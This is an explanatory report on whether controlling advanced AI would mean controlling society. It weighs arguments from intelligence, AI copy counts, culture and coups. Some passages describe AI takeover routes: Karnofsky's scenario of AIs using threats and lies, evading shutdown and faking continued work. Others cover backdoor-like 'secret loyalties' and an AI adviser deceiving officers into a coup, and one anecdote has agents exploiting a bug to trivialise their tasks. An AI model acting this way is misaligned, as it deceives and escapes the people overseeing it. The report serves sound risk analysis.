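# Would control of advanced AI mean control of society? The argument that intelligence brings power, and its critics

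## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) hold that whoever controls sufficiently capable AI could come to control society. They usually argue that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because humans are better at planning, learning and working together, and that AI might supply abilities of that kind in bulk to whoever directs it. Critics answer that people mostly get power from other things, such as public office and the trust of others, and that even a brilliant plan takes time to carry out because it depends on factories, experiments and voters. By October 2026 the debate had reached the general press. In *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, a New York Times interview, Klein (2026) invited the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to put the sceptical case.

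The claim runs together three steps, which are easier to judge apart:

1. More capable AI can get more done in the world.
2. That ability passes to whoever controls the AI.
3. The ability is great enough to control society.

People who accept one of these steps often write as if they had accepted all three. For example, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". This is a strong form of step 1. But humanity as a whole doesn't own the data centres, and the sentence leaves open which people would get the power and whether they would have enough of it to rule everyone else.

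A critic can deny any one of the three steps and accept the other two. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance makes some error unavoidable in both tasks and that humans already perform close to that limit. If they are right, better AI would help little with the tasks a would-be ruler cares about most, even if it helped a great deal with chemistry. They also expect large economic effects to take decades, because those effects depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by people and organisations.

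The physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to step 2. He writes in the subtitle of his essay *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". On that view, even if the AI were as powerful as its builders hope, they would end up with no power.

Someone could dispute step 3 while granting that AI will obediently do enormous amounts of work. They might think its owner would just be a very rich company, still constrained by courts, elections and armies. Even the largest countries and companies are now far from controlling society. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and that Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6% of it. Hadshar thinks AI could close that gap, but she also writes that having really good AI "doesn't automatically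 put you in charge of key institutions". *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay of historical analogies, supports step 3, arguing that a "strategic edge can render formal checks and balances practically irrelevant".

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, a definition this report calls the goal sense. His questioner replied that the world's most powerful politicians must then be its most intelligent people. Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person ever. He conceded that he had "basically defined intelligence as power".

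The other meaning, the problem-solving sense, is skill at reasoning, learning and technical problems, regardless of how much influence its holder has. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, uses the word in roughly this way. He means a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he says in a note that he does not mean "achieving objectives". His cluster is still wider than what Patel means when he talks about manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes, because it includes communication, and someone who communicates very well already has part of what it takes to gain influence.

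AI systems are becoming more intelligent, and intelligence brings power, so AI systems are becoming more powerful. This argument looks good but fails if "intelligent" and "intelligence" are used in different senses in the two premises. In the goal sense, "intelligence brings power" is nearly true by definition, since an agent that can achieve its goals in many domains has a lot of power. But the premise that AI systems are becoming more intelligent then needs evidence that they get results in the world, including where people resist, and exam scores and mathematical proofs can't supply that. In the problem-solving sense, exam scores and proofs do support the premise about AI, but "intelligence brings power" becomes an empirical claim that could be true, false, or true up to a point.

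Carlsmith gives a reason to treat the empirical claim as open. He takes the comparison with chimpanzees seriously but calls it "far from airtight", because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to them. The claim depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when more intelligence is applied to a task and everything else stays fixed. Returns might be very high for proving theorems and low for getting a bill through a parliament. If so, no single answer covers "power" in general.

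The circularity can also return through the definition of superintelligence. Carlsmith quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain people care about. If those domains include politics and persuasion, a superintelligence has political skill by definition, and the open question becomes whether the way companies now train AI will produce one at all. Patel doubts that it will do so directly, since training a system to be very good at coding makes it good at coding, but not necessarily at other things.

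Carlsmith explicitly builds a link to power into his definition of "advanced capabilities". An AI system has them if it beats the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at a high level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. He adds that the list can change as society and technology change. Hacking, for instance, would presumably give less power if every bank and ministry had equally good AI defending its networks.

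Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the word "intelligence" because they think it has no clear meaning as a comparison between species and can't be measured on a single scale. They speak instead of capability, meaning what an AI system can do once it has a task and the tools and access it needs. They distinguish capability from power, and power from loss of control. Growing capability may give AI systems more power, which may lead to humans losing control. They say people who fear superintelligence doubt that very capable systems can be kept from power, and so focus on alignment, the attempt to make powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and want to keep the systems from acquiring that power.

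### Power to do things and power over people

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales uses the word the same way in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* and gives money as the obvious example. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". The definitions differ slightly, since a bank balance counts as power for Carlsmith before anyone spends it, while Narayanan and Kapoor care about what a person can actually change. For this claim, the definitions can be combined so that power means the ability to change one's surroundings, including what other people do, in pursuit of a wide range of goals.

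The phrase "including what other people do" covers a distinction that much of the argument depends on. Bales separates *power-to*, the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, from *power-over*, the ability to get other people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. His example of power-to is a researcher who finds a cure for cancer and gets rich. Both the researcher and the patients can then do much more than before, and nobody loses anything. Power-over always involves another person, but that person may have no complaint. A basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power-over.

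He uses these terms to show that one argument for expecting humans to lose power is invalid as it stands, because it uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it; AI will gain power; so humans will lose it. The first premise is true of power-over but false of power-to. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power is useful for almost any goal, and this is a reason to expect them to seek power-to.

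The claim about controllers risks the same slide from power-to to power-over. "More capable AI can get more done" is about power-to, while "control of society" is about power-over, so something has to connect them. Bales describes two connections. The first is scarcity, because some resources are limited, and an actor who takes most of the land, energy or factories leaves less for everyone else. The second is that an actor with great power-to can use it to gain power over people, or to change the world so much that others must live with the results. Both are possible, but not automatic. The outcome also depends on how many people have the ability. If every firm and household had equally good AI, everyone's power-to might rise a great deal without anyone gaining power over anyone else.

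### Control of an AI system and control of society

The controller of an AI system is the person, firm or government whose instructions the system actually follows. This may not be the legal owner. Hadshar discusses "secret loyalties", where someone trains a system to seem to serve its official user while it works for somebody else. An army that bought such a system would own it but not control it. Researchers have trained AI systems with hidden objectives, though so far only very basic ones that are easy to detect.

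Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor describe as control is restraint, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs when something goes wrong. An operator can restrain a system in these ways and still not get what he wants from it. Step 2 requires a stronger form of control, in which the system effectively pursues the controller's aims.

Control of society means the ability to settle the decisions that matter most in a society without needing the consent of others. As with power-over, having the ability is enough, so a controller who could overrule the legislature but chooses not to is still in control. Hadshar has a related but larger worry about power concentration, in which a small group gains great and unchecked power over everyone else. In the most extreme case, a handful of people would make all of the important decisions about the future. One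 route she describes is an AI workforce, in which many copies of AI systems do work that would otherwise need human staff. The small group would then not have to persuade those staff to go along with its plans. She also points out that no institution today, including the most powerful government, makes all of the important decisions, so even a successful coup in one country could leave its leaders far from that extreme.

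Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination, and he argues that a single AI project might gain one. Controlling one society takes much less. A government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove from power, even if foreign rivals with equally good AI kept it from expanding abroad. People living under that government would therefore find little reassurance in an argument that nobody will achieve a decisive strategic advantage.

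The discussion so far has assumed that humans control the AI, but in the other version of the claim the AI itself holds the power. Carlsmith and Bales mostly write about that version, as does *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which warns of a system that is better than humans at keeping power. Hadshar writes about the human version. The Guardian, in a passage quoted in Worstall's *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, argued that private firms could gain the upper hand over governments even if AI never escapes human control. Worstall accepts the "vast new powers" for the sake of argument and disputes only who should have them. He would rather they went to people who want money than to people who want to rule.

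Which version of the claim applies depends on whether step 2 holds. If the AI keeps doing what its controller wants, any power it wins belongs to the controller. If it pursues its own aims, the controller loses their say along with everyone else. Bales calls humanity "disenfranchised" when humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A dictator who ruled the world through obedient AI would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be deciding, even though nearly every living person would have lost their say. Hadshar thinks many scenarios would involve some of both outcomes. One could imagine, for instance, a ruler who gives all the orders but bases them on briefings that his AI systems write and he can't check.

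### How capable the leading systems are in 2026

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, separates capability, generality and autonomy, and argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that the same combination would let digital systems replace them wholesale. The AI systems he described each lacked at least one of the three. Reports from 2026 describe rapid progress, above all in capability and autonomy. According to Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, OpenAI said in September that thousands of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had produced a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. A mathematician at Anthropic believes he has proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude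 model, a claim that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes as unverified. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating on its own scale, in one of its models. Most of this comes from the companies' accounts of their own products. If it holds up, it is evidence for step 1, but much weaker evidence for steps 2 and 3.

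## The case that greater intelligence brings greater power

The argument usually starts with a comparison between species. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their fate now depends mostly on people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2016) attributes this to capabilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. He reasons that if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, they could also become extremely powerful, possibly beyond human control. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this the "second species" argument. In his version, intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and AI systems will eventually do those things better. If they then don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

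Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the argument to general readers in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. They argue that a machine far better than humanity at both would achieve the outcome it was steering towards, and they expect humanity not to survive that outcome. "Steering" puts their definition close to the goal sense of intelligence, so they still have to show that companies will build such machines.

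The comparison is only a single case, and Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice counts against it. Anyone who relies on the comparison still has to explain how greater intelligence would help the machine or whoever directs it.

### How one ability could supply the others

Bostrom's explanation is a set of "cognitive superpowers". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on them, an AI that wanted to control the world would have these uses for five of them:

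- intelligence amplification, to make itself smarter
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support, escape human control and get people to act as it wants
- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and again to escape
- technology research, to create military technology, among other things

The sixth is economic productivity, which brings in money.

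An AI wouldn't have to start with all six abilities. If it were very good at AI research, it might build itself the social skills it lacked. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant suggested several other routes. An AI that was brilliant at manipulation could get human AI researchers to improve it. One that was good at hacking or trading could raise a lot of money and then recruit those researchers with only ordinary social skills. One that could invent things could sell its inventions, provided it understood how to operate in the economy. Another participant worried about an AI that was superhuman only at finance or war. If it worked inside a hedge fund or a national military, people might not stop it in time, and "the AI or its master" could use the resulting disruption to gain control elsewhere.

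Some of these conversions are much more certain than others. People use money to hire researchers every day, but whether skill at AI research would turn into skill at politics is a guess. There is reason to doubt that it would happen quickly, because an AI improves through feedback, and political feedback can be slow. A program runs or crashes within seconds, while a party may wait until election day to learn whether its strategy worked. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, describes a general form of this difficulty, which it calls the Evaluation Problem. Nobody yet knows how to score general ability above human level quickly and reliably, and without such scores self-improvement might stall or go wrong.

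### What a digital mind has that a brain lacks

Bostrom also distinguishes three ways to be more intelligent than a human, described in *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's guide to an earlier chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't do at all. The case for speed and collective superintelligence is better supported because it follows from how computers work, while the case for quality superintelligence rests largely on analogies such as the comparison with gorillas.

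By Bostrom's figures, electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Thought speeds up far less, because each step of reasoning takes an enormous number of component steps. Amodei expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he says slow software or the physical world may hold it back. Even a tenfold speedup can be more useful than extra staff. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel are only a bit quicker than one.

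A company can duplicate a trained AI and everything in its memory, whereas training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first. It can also pause, back up and restart the copies. Genewein and colleagues use this to answer the worry that research keeps getting harder. They cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many extra people takes years. A company whose AI researchers were as good as human ones could probably run 18 times as many within hours by reassigning computers, or within weeks by installing new ones.

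The copies can also share what they learn. People pass on knowledge by talking and writing, which is slow and loses a lot. AI systems can give each other complete records of what they saw and did, and copies of one model can also pool the numerical adjustments by which they learn. The DeepMind paper cautions that a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always contain what a learner needs to make good decisions itself.

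Shared memory should make coordination easier too. In a large company, information passes up through layers of managers because no chief executive can listen to ten thousand people. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind give the example of an AI chief executive or politician who could almost literally talk to every employee or voter. Bostrom adds that copies of an AI could have the same goals. That helps coordination only if they also have the same instructions, since two copies working for rival candidates would be opponents. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether identical copies would also lack the variety that makes a human team better than its members.

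Finally, an AI can run in a growing data centre, move to better hardware and use far more working memory than any person has, while a human brain is limited by the size of the skull. Partly for this reason, Genewein and colleagues think groups of AI systems are unlikely to level off near human ability. They expect the gap between AI and humans to widen with time, because all of these advantages grow as computers improve and human brains don't improve with them.

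Their standard for superintelligence is correspondingly high. A superintelligence would have to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It would have to do this across virtually all tasks, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

They also insist that such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It couldn't send a signal faster than light or solve problems that logic shows to be unsolvable, and it would still have to wait for experiments and construction. Two of the limits they list matter especially for power over people. One is that measurements are never perfect or complete, which caps how well anyone can predict or control anything. The other is that economies and societies may be too complex to simulate precisely enough, in which case a plan for changing one could only be tested in real time.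 But they say such limits rarely settle whether a particular feat is possible. For example, no computer can play perfect chess, but computers still play extremely well.

### The argument from numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs could overpower humanity through numbers alone. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, but not one that is any smarter. Training such a system takes vastly more computing than running it for a day or a year, so once training is finished, the developer can use the same computers to run many copies at once.

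His inputs draw on a report by Ajeya Cotra about how much computing human-level AI might need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives the running time that the training budget would buy:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

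The developer could use those 300 million years to run 300 million copies for one year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the computers they had, which might quickly increase their number to billions.

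Karnofsky sketches how a large population of AI copies could turn its numbers into power. The copies recruit human allies with promises, threats or lies, and the allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. From these sites, the AIs make money, break into other networks and develop weapons. People might try to switch the machines off, and Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way round it, for instance by making every copy appear to be still working for the company. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

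Karnofsky calls the details speculative. He also asks the reader to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it. If AIs were spread among many firms and governments and stayed loyal to them, the 300 million would not all act together.

Several of the inputs look different now:

| Input | Cold Takes | More recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Date | around 2036 | Amodei: computer clusters of the necessary size by about 2027 |
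| Number of copies | about 300 million, for a year | Amodei: "millions" |
| Speed of each copy | not specified; counted as one human worker | Amodei: 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Cost of running a copy | fixed at 10^14 FLOP per second | Genewein and colleagues: for a fixed workload, at least four times cheaper every year |

The two totals are closer than they look. One million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, and Amodei expects more than one million copies. The projected date has changed a lot, although Amodei's date of 2027 refers to the size of the computing clusters. Using them this way would still require a model good enough to be worth copying.

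The least certain input is the computing power needed to run each copy. Karnofsky took a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. Using the central estimate with the same training budget would reduce the number of copies from 300 million to about 30 million, though he says that her central assumptions taken together would give a higher figure than his. Since then, developers have found that models often do better when they compute for longer before answering, so the computing power a copy needs depends on how much reasoning its task requires. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might need much more computing power than today's. If each copy needed a hundred times as much as Karnofsky assumed, the developer in his scenario would have 3 million workers, about as many as a very large employer has now.

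Other trends push the number up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra machines, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms to get about 11, then round down. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to add more than one copy per living person for every copy running today. Even without the growth in investment, work that costs $1 billion in computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. But at those prices almost anyone could buy it, so a developer's competitors could have an enormous workforce too, unless the developer has a better model that they can't get.

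It is also unclear how much more a larger workforce would get done. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances from four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about the same factor, which would mean the extra scientists had added roughly nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first, and one doubted that progress would be unchanged if we returned to the scientific establishment of the 1700s. The count is informal, and the reply is persuasive, since a few hundred engineers could hardly have produced modern chips. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that 300 million copies of an AI would produce 300 million times as much as one.

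### Brains or culture

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) disputes the premise of the species comparison, that individual intelligence made humans powerful ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). Without shared discoveries and large-scale cooperation, she argues, human-level intelligence gets you "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." She compares Alice, a stone-age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in modern America who can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Bob can do this because other people made, shared and saved up discoveries, and because things like banks and the internet let huge numbers of people work together.

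If she is right, we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than a person to do what a society does. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. By her reckoning, anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent even better weapons alone is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. An AI twice as smart as any human could buy a larger share of the technology available to everyone else, but it wouldn't have technology twice as good.

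Grace adds evidence that intelligence doesn't reliably beat other advantages. "Elephants have not in any sense won over gnats," she writes. Among humans, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far from domination. Grace uses chess to show that human ability can vary a great deal, in answer to the objection that humans are too similar for such comparisons to tell us much. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, and the gap between amateurs and random play may be no larger. But a gap of that size decides practically every chess game, so her example helps her only if struggles for power involve more luck than chess does and more advantages that players bring from outside the game.

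She also asks how much room there is for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful human, and forks could be improved only slightly. In contests there is plenty of room to beat an opponent, but neither side gains if both improve. She imagines excellent virtual prosecutors facing equally good virtual defence lawyers, which leaves the balance between them unchanged. That is reassuring only while both sides have good lawyers, because a controller who kept the best AI for himself would not face an equal opponent.

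Grace also objects that the usual argument implies corporations should have taken over the world, which they haven't. They pursue goals, they can do things far beyond any individual, and their goals don't match everyone else's. A defender could reply that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, a restraint that an AI workforce would remove. Grace accepts that human restraint might explain the difference, but says the argument then has to include it.

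The culture objection weakens Bostrom's argument less than it first appears to. One contributor to *Superintelligence 8* summarises the argument as already including culture, since slightly better mental faculties let humans pass on knowledge better, and that made the species successful. The contributor then asks why general intelligence should be considered the cause, when the important change might have been a specific knack for storing and communicating information. Grace makes a similar suggestion about the differences between humans and other primates, though she argues mostly from everyday comparisons and says in a note that she hasn't read what seems to be the standard book on the subject. But which ability made humans successful may not matter much for predicting what AI will do, because AI systems are likely to be good at communicating as well.

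The main rejoinder is that a large population of AI systems could take over existing human culture by reading it, and then build on it among themselves. Genewein and colleagues think that the culture of superintelligent systems could eventually evolve much faster than human culture, because each system could pass on its experience without putting it into words. They describe an early, small-scale example in which researchers had a group of AI agents prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread through the group. Some of the other agents spontaneously tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The example supports the rejoinder in that the agents passed on a discovery, but their split into factions counts against the assumption that many AIs will act as one.

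An AI culture might also run out of new ideas. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the paper, argues that systems trained on human writing may only recombine concepts that humans already have. The paper suggests that a model whose training data ended before Newton would probably never have arrived at general relativity. If so, AI systems could be very fast and numerous without discovering much that was fundamentally new. They could still be formidable at work that needs only existing ideas, which includes most of business and government.

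Grace concedes most of this reply. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat humans at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which would leave them better placed than the argument from individual intelligence suggests. She also thinks their power depends on the total amount of AI thinking. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, she says, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Karnofsky uses his arithmetic to try to estimate where an actual developer would fall between those two levels.

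The first step of the claim, that more capable AI can get more done, still holds despite the culture objection, but much more for large populations of AI systems with access to human knowledge and tools than for a single clever machine. The third step, that this is enough to control society, doesn't follow from the species comparison. Humans gained power over gorillas without needing gorillas to hire them, pay them or let them own anything. AI systems start out inside a human society, and Grace points out that what they can do will depend on what people allow. She expects that humans will probably own the systems and keep what they earn. She gives this as a reason to think the systems won't gain power easily, but their owners would still gain the money.

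## The case that whoever controls the AI would control society

The owners Grace describes would be rich, but rich people can't currently rule a country just by spending money. They need employees, officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order, resign, work slowly or talk to a journalist. The main argument for the third step of the claim is that an AI workforce could do those people's jobs, so whoever controlled it would no longer need their cooperation.

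To show how many people large undertakings now need, Hadshar cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon, which takes 1.5 million to run. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that launching a coup or invading a country also takes many willing people, which limits how extreme the plans can be. She expects AI to remove this limit, so that a small group could do things most people would find abhorrent.

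The Manhattan Project also suggests that the limit is weaker than it sounds, because people often cooperate with a project without agreeing to its purpose. Most of the project's workers didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, so they could hardly have refused for that reason.

Still, refusals matter, because even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, makes this point and cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as one example of officials refusing. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the resignations caused an uproar and Nixon left office within a year. If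 AI systems that followed every instruction had held those posts, they would have fired the prosecutor without anyone resigning.

Hadshar thinks AI would also make it much easier to turn money into labour. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find willing people with the right skills. With AI, the billionaire would only have to buy more computing power, though Hadshar accepts that this could run short too. The wealthy could then turn money into work, and that work into more money, faster than they do now.

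Everyone else would lose bargaining power. Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that people have and nobody can take from them. Slavery is an exception, although slave owners still needed overseers and guards. If AI could do all valuable work, including the guarding, most people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

### How few people a coup needs

Past coups give some idea of how much cooperation a few people need to take control of a whole country. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others will do. An officer who hears that a coup has begun usually can't tell whether it will succeed, and, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, choosing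 the wrong side is extremely dangerous. So he tries to guess which side the other officers will choose.

So the side with more soldiers or more public support doesn't necessarily win. A reviewer of the book, in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, had once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys found that most people there rejected military rule. After reading Singh, the reviewer decided that this reasoning was mistaken. Plotters need the rest of the army to believe that the coup has already succeeded, and they have often tried to create this belief by seizing the main radio station.

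A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite figures collected by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, in which sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They also list Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba in the 1960s. French troops put him back in office within days, which shows how much plotters depend on everyone else standing aside.

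These were all countries where soldiers had reason to think a coup might work. Singh studied seven attempts in Ghana alone between 1967 and 1981. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, written about ten years ago, a military that has already staged a successful coup is much more likely to try again. At that time, 22 of the 29 coups and attempts since 2010 had taken place in the world's least developed countries. Hadshar says coups almost never happen in mature democracies. In those countries, an officer who hears about a coup expects his colleagues to oppose it, so he opposes it too, and a coup by ten soldiers would fail.

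The evidence on coups therefore supports only part of the argument about AI. It shows that plotters can manage with very few active helpers, even without new technology, but that they need the passive cooperation of thousands of soldiers who decide not to intervene. AI would have to change whether soldiers intervene to make coups likely in places like Britain or the United States.

It might do so by replacing the people who decide. If an army consisted mostly of machines that followed one person's orders, there would be no coordination game, because the machines wouldn't be guessing what the others would do. It might also change what human officers believe. Davidson and colleagues imagine officers who all rely on the same AI adviser, which tells each of them that the rest of the army already supports the coup. This would serve the same purpose as the radio station, perhaps more effectively,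 since the officers would trust the adviser.

### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues call an AI system "singularly loyal" if it serves only one person or small group, whereas human staff would also have obligations to the law or the public. They don't expect AI systems to be like this by default, but they think leaders would push for it, often with a respectable reason. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival power is rising. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without making clear which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup.

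The obvious remedy is to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. This would restore the check that human soldiers provide, and possibly strengthen it, because a robot has no career or family to protect. But someone has to decide what is illegal, and in a constitutional crisis a president and a legislature may each accuse the other of breaking the law. Robots that accepted whatever the supreme court said would let the judges stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a court that suddenly claimed to run the country, but it's hard to write that common sense into a rule. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems are easier to deceive than people because they have less information about their situation. Armies may also dislike the idea of weapons that can refuse orders. Military AI systems now follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law.

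The secret loyalties described earlier would be harder to guard against. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies. They expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of developing their successors, with fewer human staff to notice problems. A hidden loyalty could then pass from one generation to the next, and eventually to systems that governments and armies use. Even careful testing by an army before it bought robots might then come too late.

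Davidson and colleagues accept that hidden loyalties might be detected. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. Detection methods are improving, and installing a loyalty might require unusual training that leaves obvious traces in the data. But they worry that inspectors might have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, or might not get to see the data.

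Their remaining concern is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations may be able to afford the best systems. A government might also merge the leading projects in the name of national security, or a company might keep its best model to itself. Like Karnofsky, Davidson and colleagues estimate how many copies of an AI one developer could run. They expect the largest AI company to have about 10^23 FLOP per second of computing power by 2030, and estimates of what a human brain does range from 10^13 to 10^17:

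$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 1\ \text{million copies} \qquad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10\ \text{billion copies}$$

They think the upper end is more plausible. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide, so a million copies would be a large research staff, while 10 billion would be about 500 times the current human workforce in the field. The estimate assumes that AI uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

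A president with such a workforce could use it to look for legal loopholes, plan election campaigns and decide which officials to replace. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't clear how much better than humans AI will become at politics, but some of what they describe would only take a lot of ordinary work. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. A leader with cheap AI labour could investigate every opponent's taxes, permits and campaign accounts and leave his allies alone. He could also replace the people who run elections. This is democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his own power. It has been a growing concern while military coups have become less common.

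To prevent all this, Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and want laws to ensure that no single person can command enough military systems to stage a coup. They also want companies to share their best systems with legislators, auditors and others, so that a leader's opponents have equally good help. They recognise that a determined leader could remove some of these protections, but they argue that many people who seize power do so because they happen to get an easy chance, so it's worth making such chances rare.

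### Gaining control without a coup

Hadshar treats coups as one kind of power grab, and power grabs as one of three routes to extreme power concentration. Her concession quoted earlier implies that she doesn't think really good AI would be enough by itself. She writes that people who are powerful now would "fight tooth and nail" to keep their power. The three routes are her attempt to explain what else would have to happen.

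Her second route is economic. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, much of that money might go to the AI's owners, who could use it to lobby politicians or fund parties, as rich people do now, but on a much larger scale. In an extreme case, a government might depend on their money so heavily that they could act without its permission.

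The third route is interference with what people can know. Almost everyone would lose out if a small group took control, including most of today's politicians and billionaires, so one would expect them to unite to stop it. But they can only do this if they notice what is happening. Hadshar thinks secrecy and speed could keep them from noticing, and so could AI advisers that slightly favour the companies that made them. She admits that people's defences against manipulation may already be good, and that this route probably wouldn't be enough alone. It also has the least research behind it of the three. This is a weakness in her account, which doesn't really explain without this route why everyone else would let a power grab succeed.

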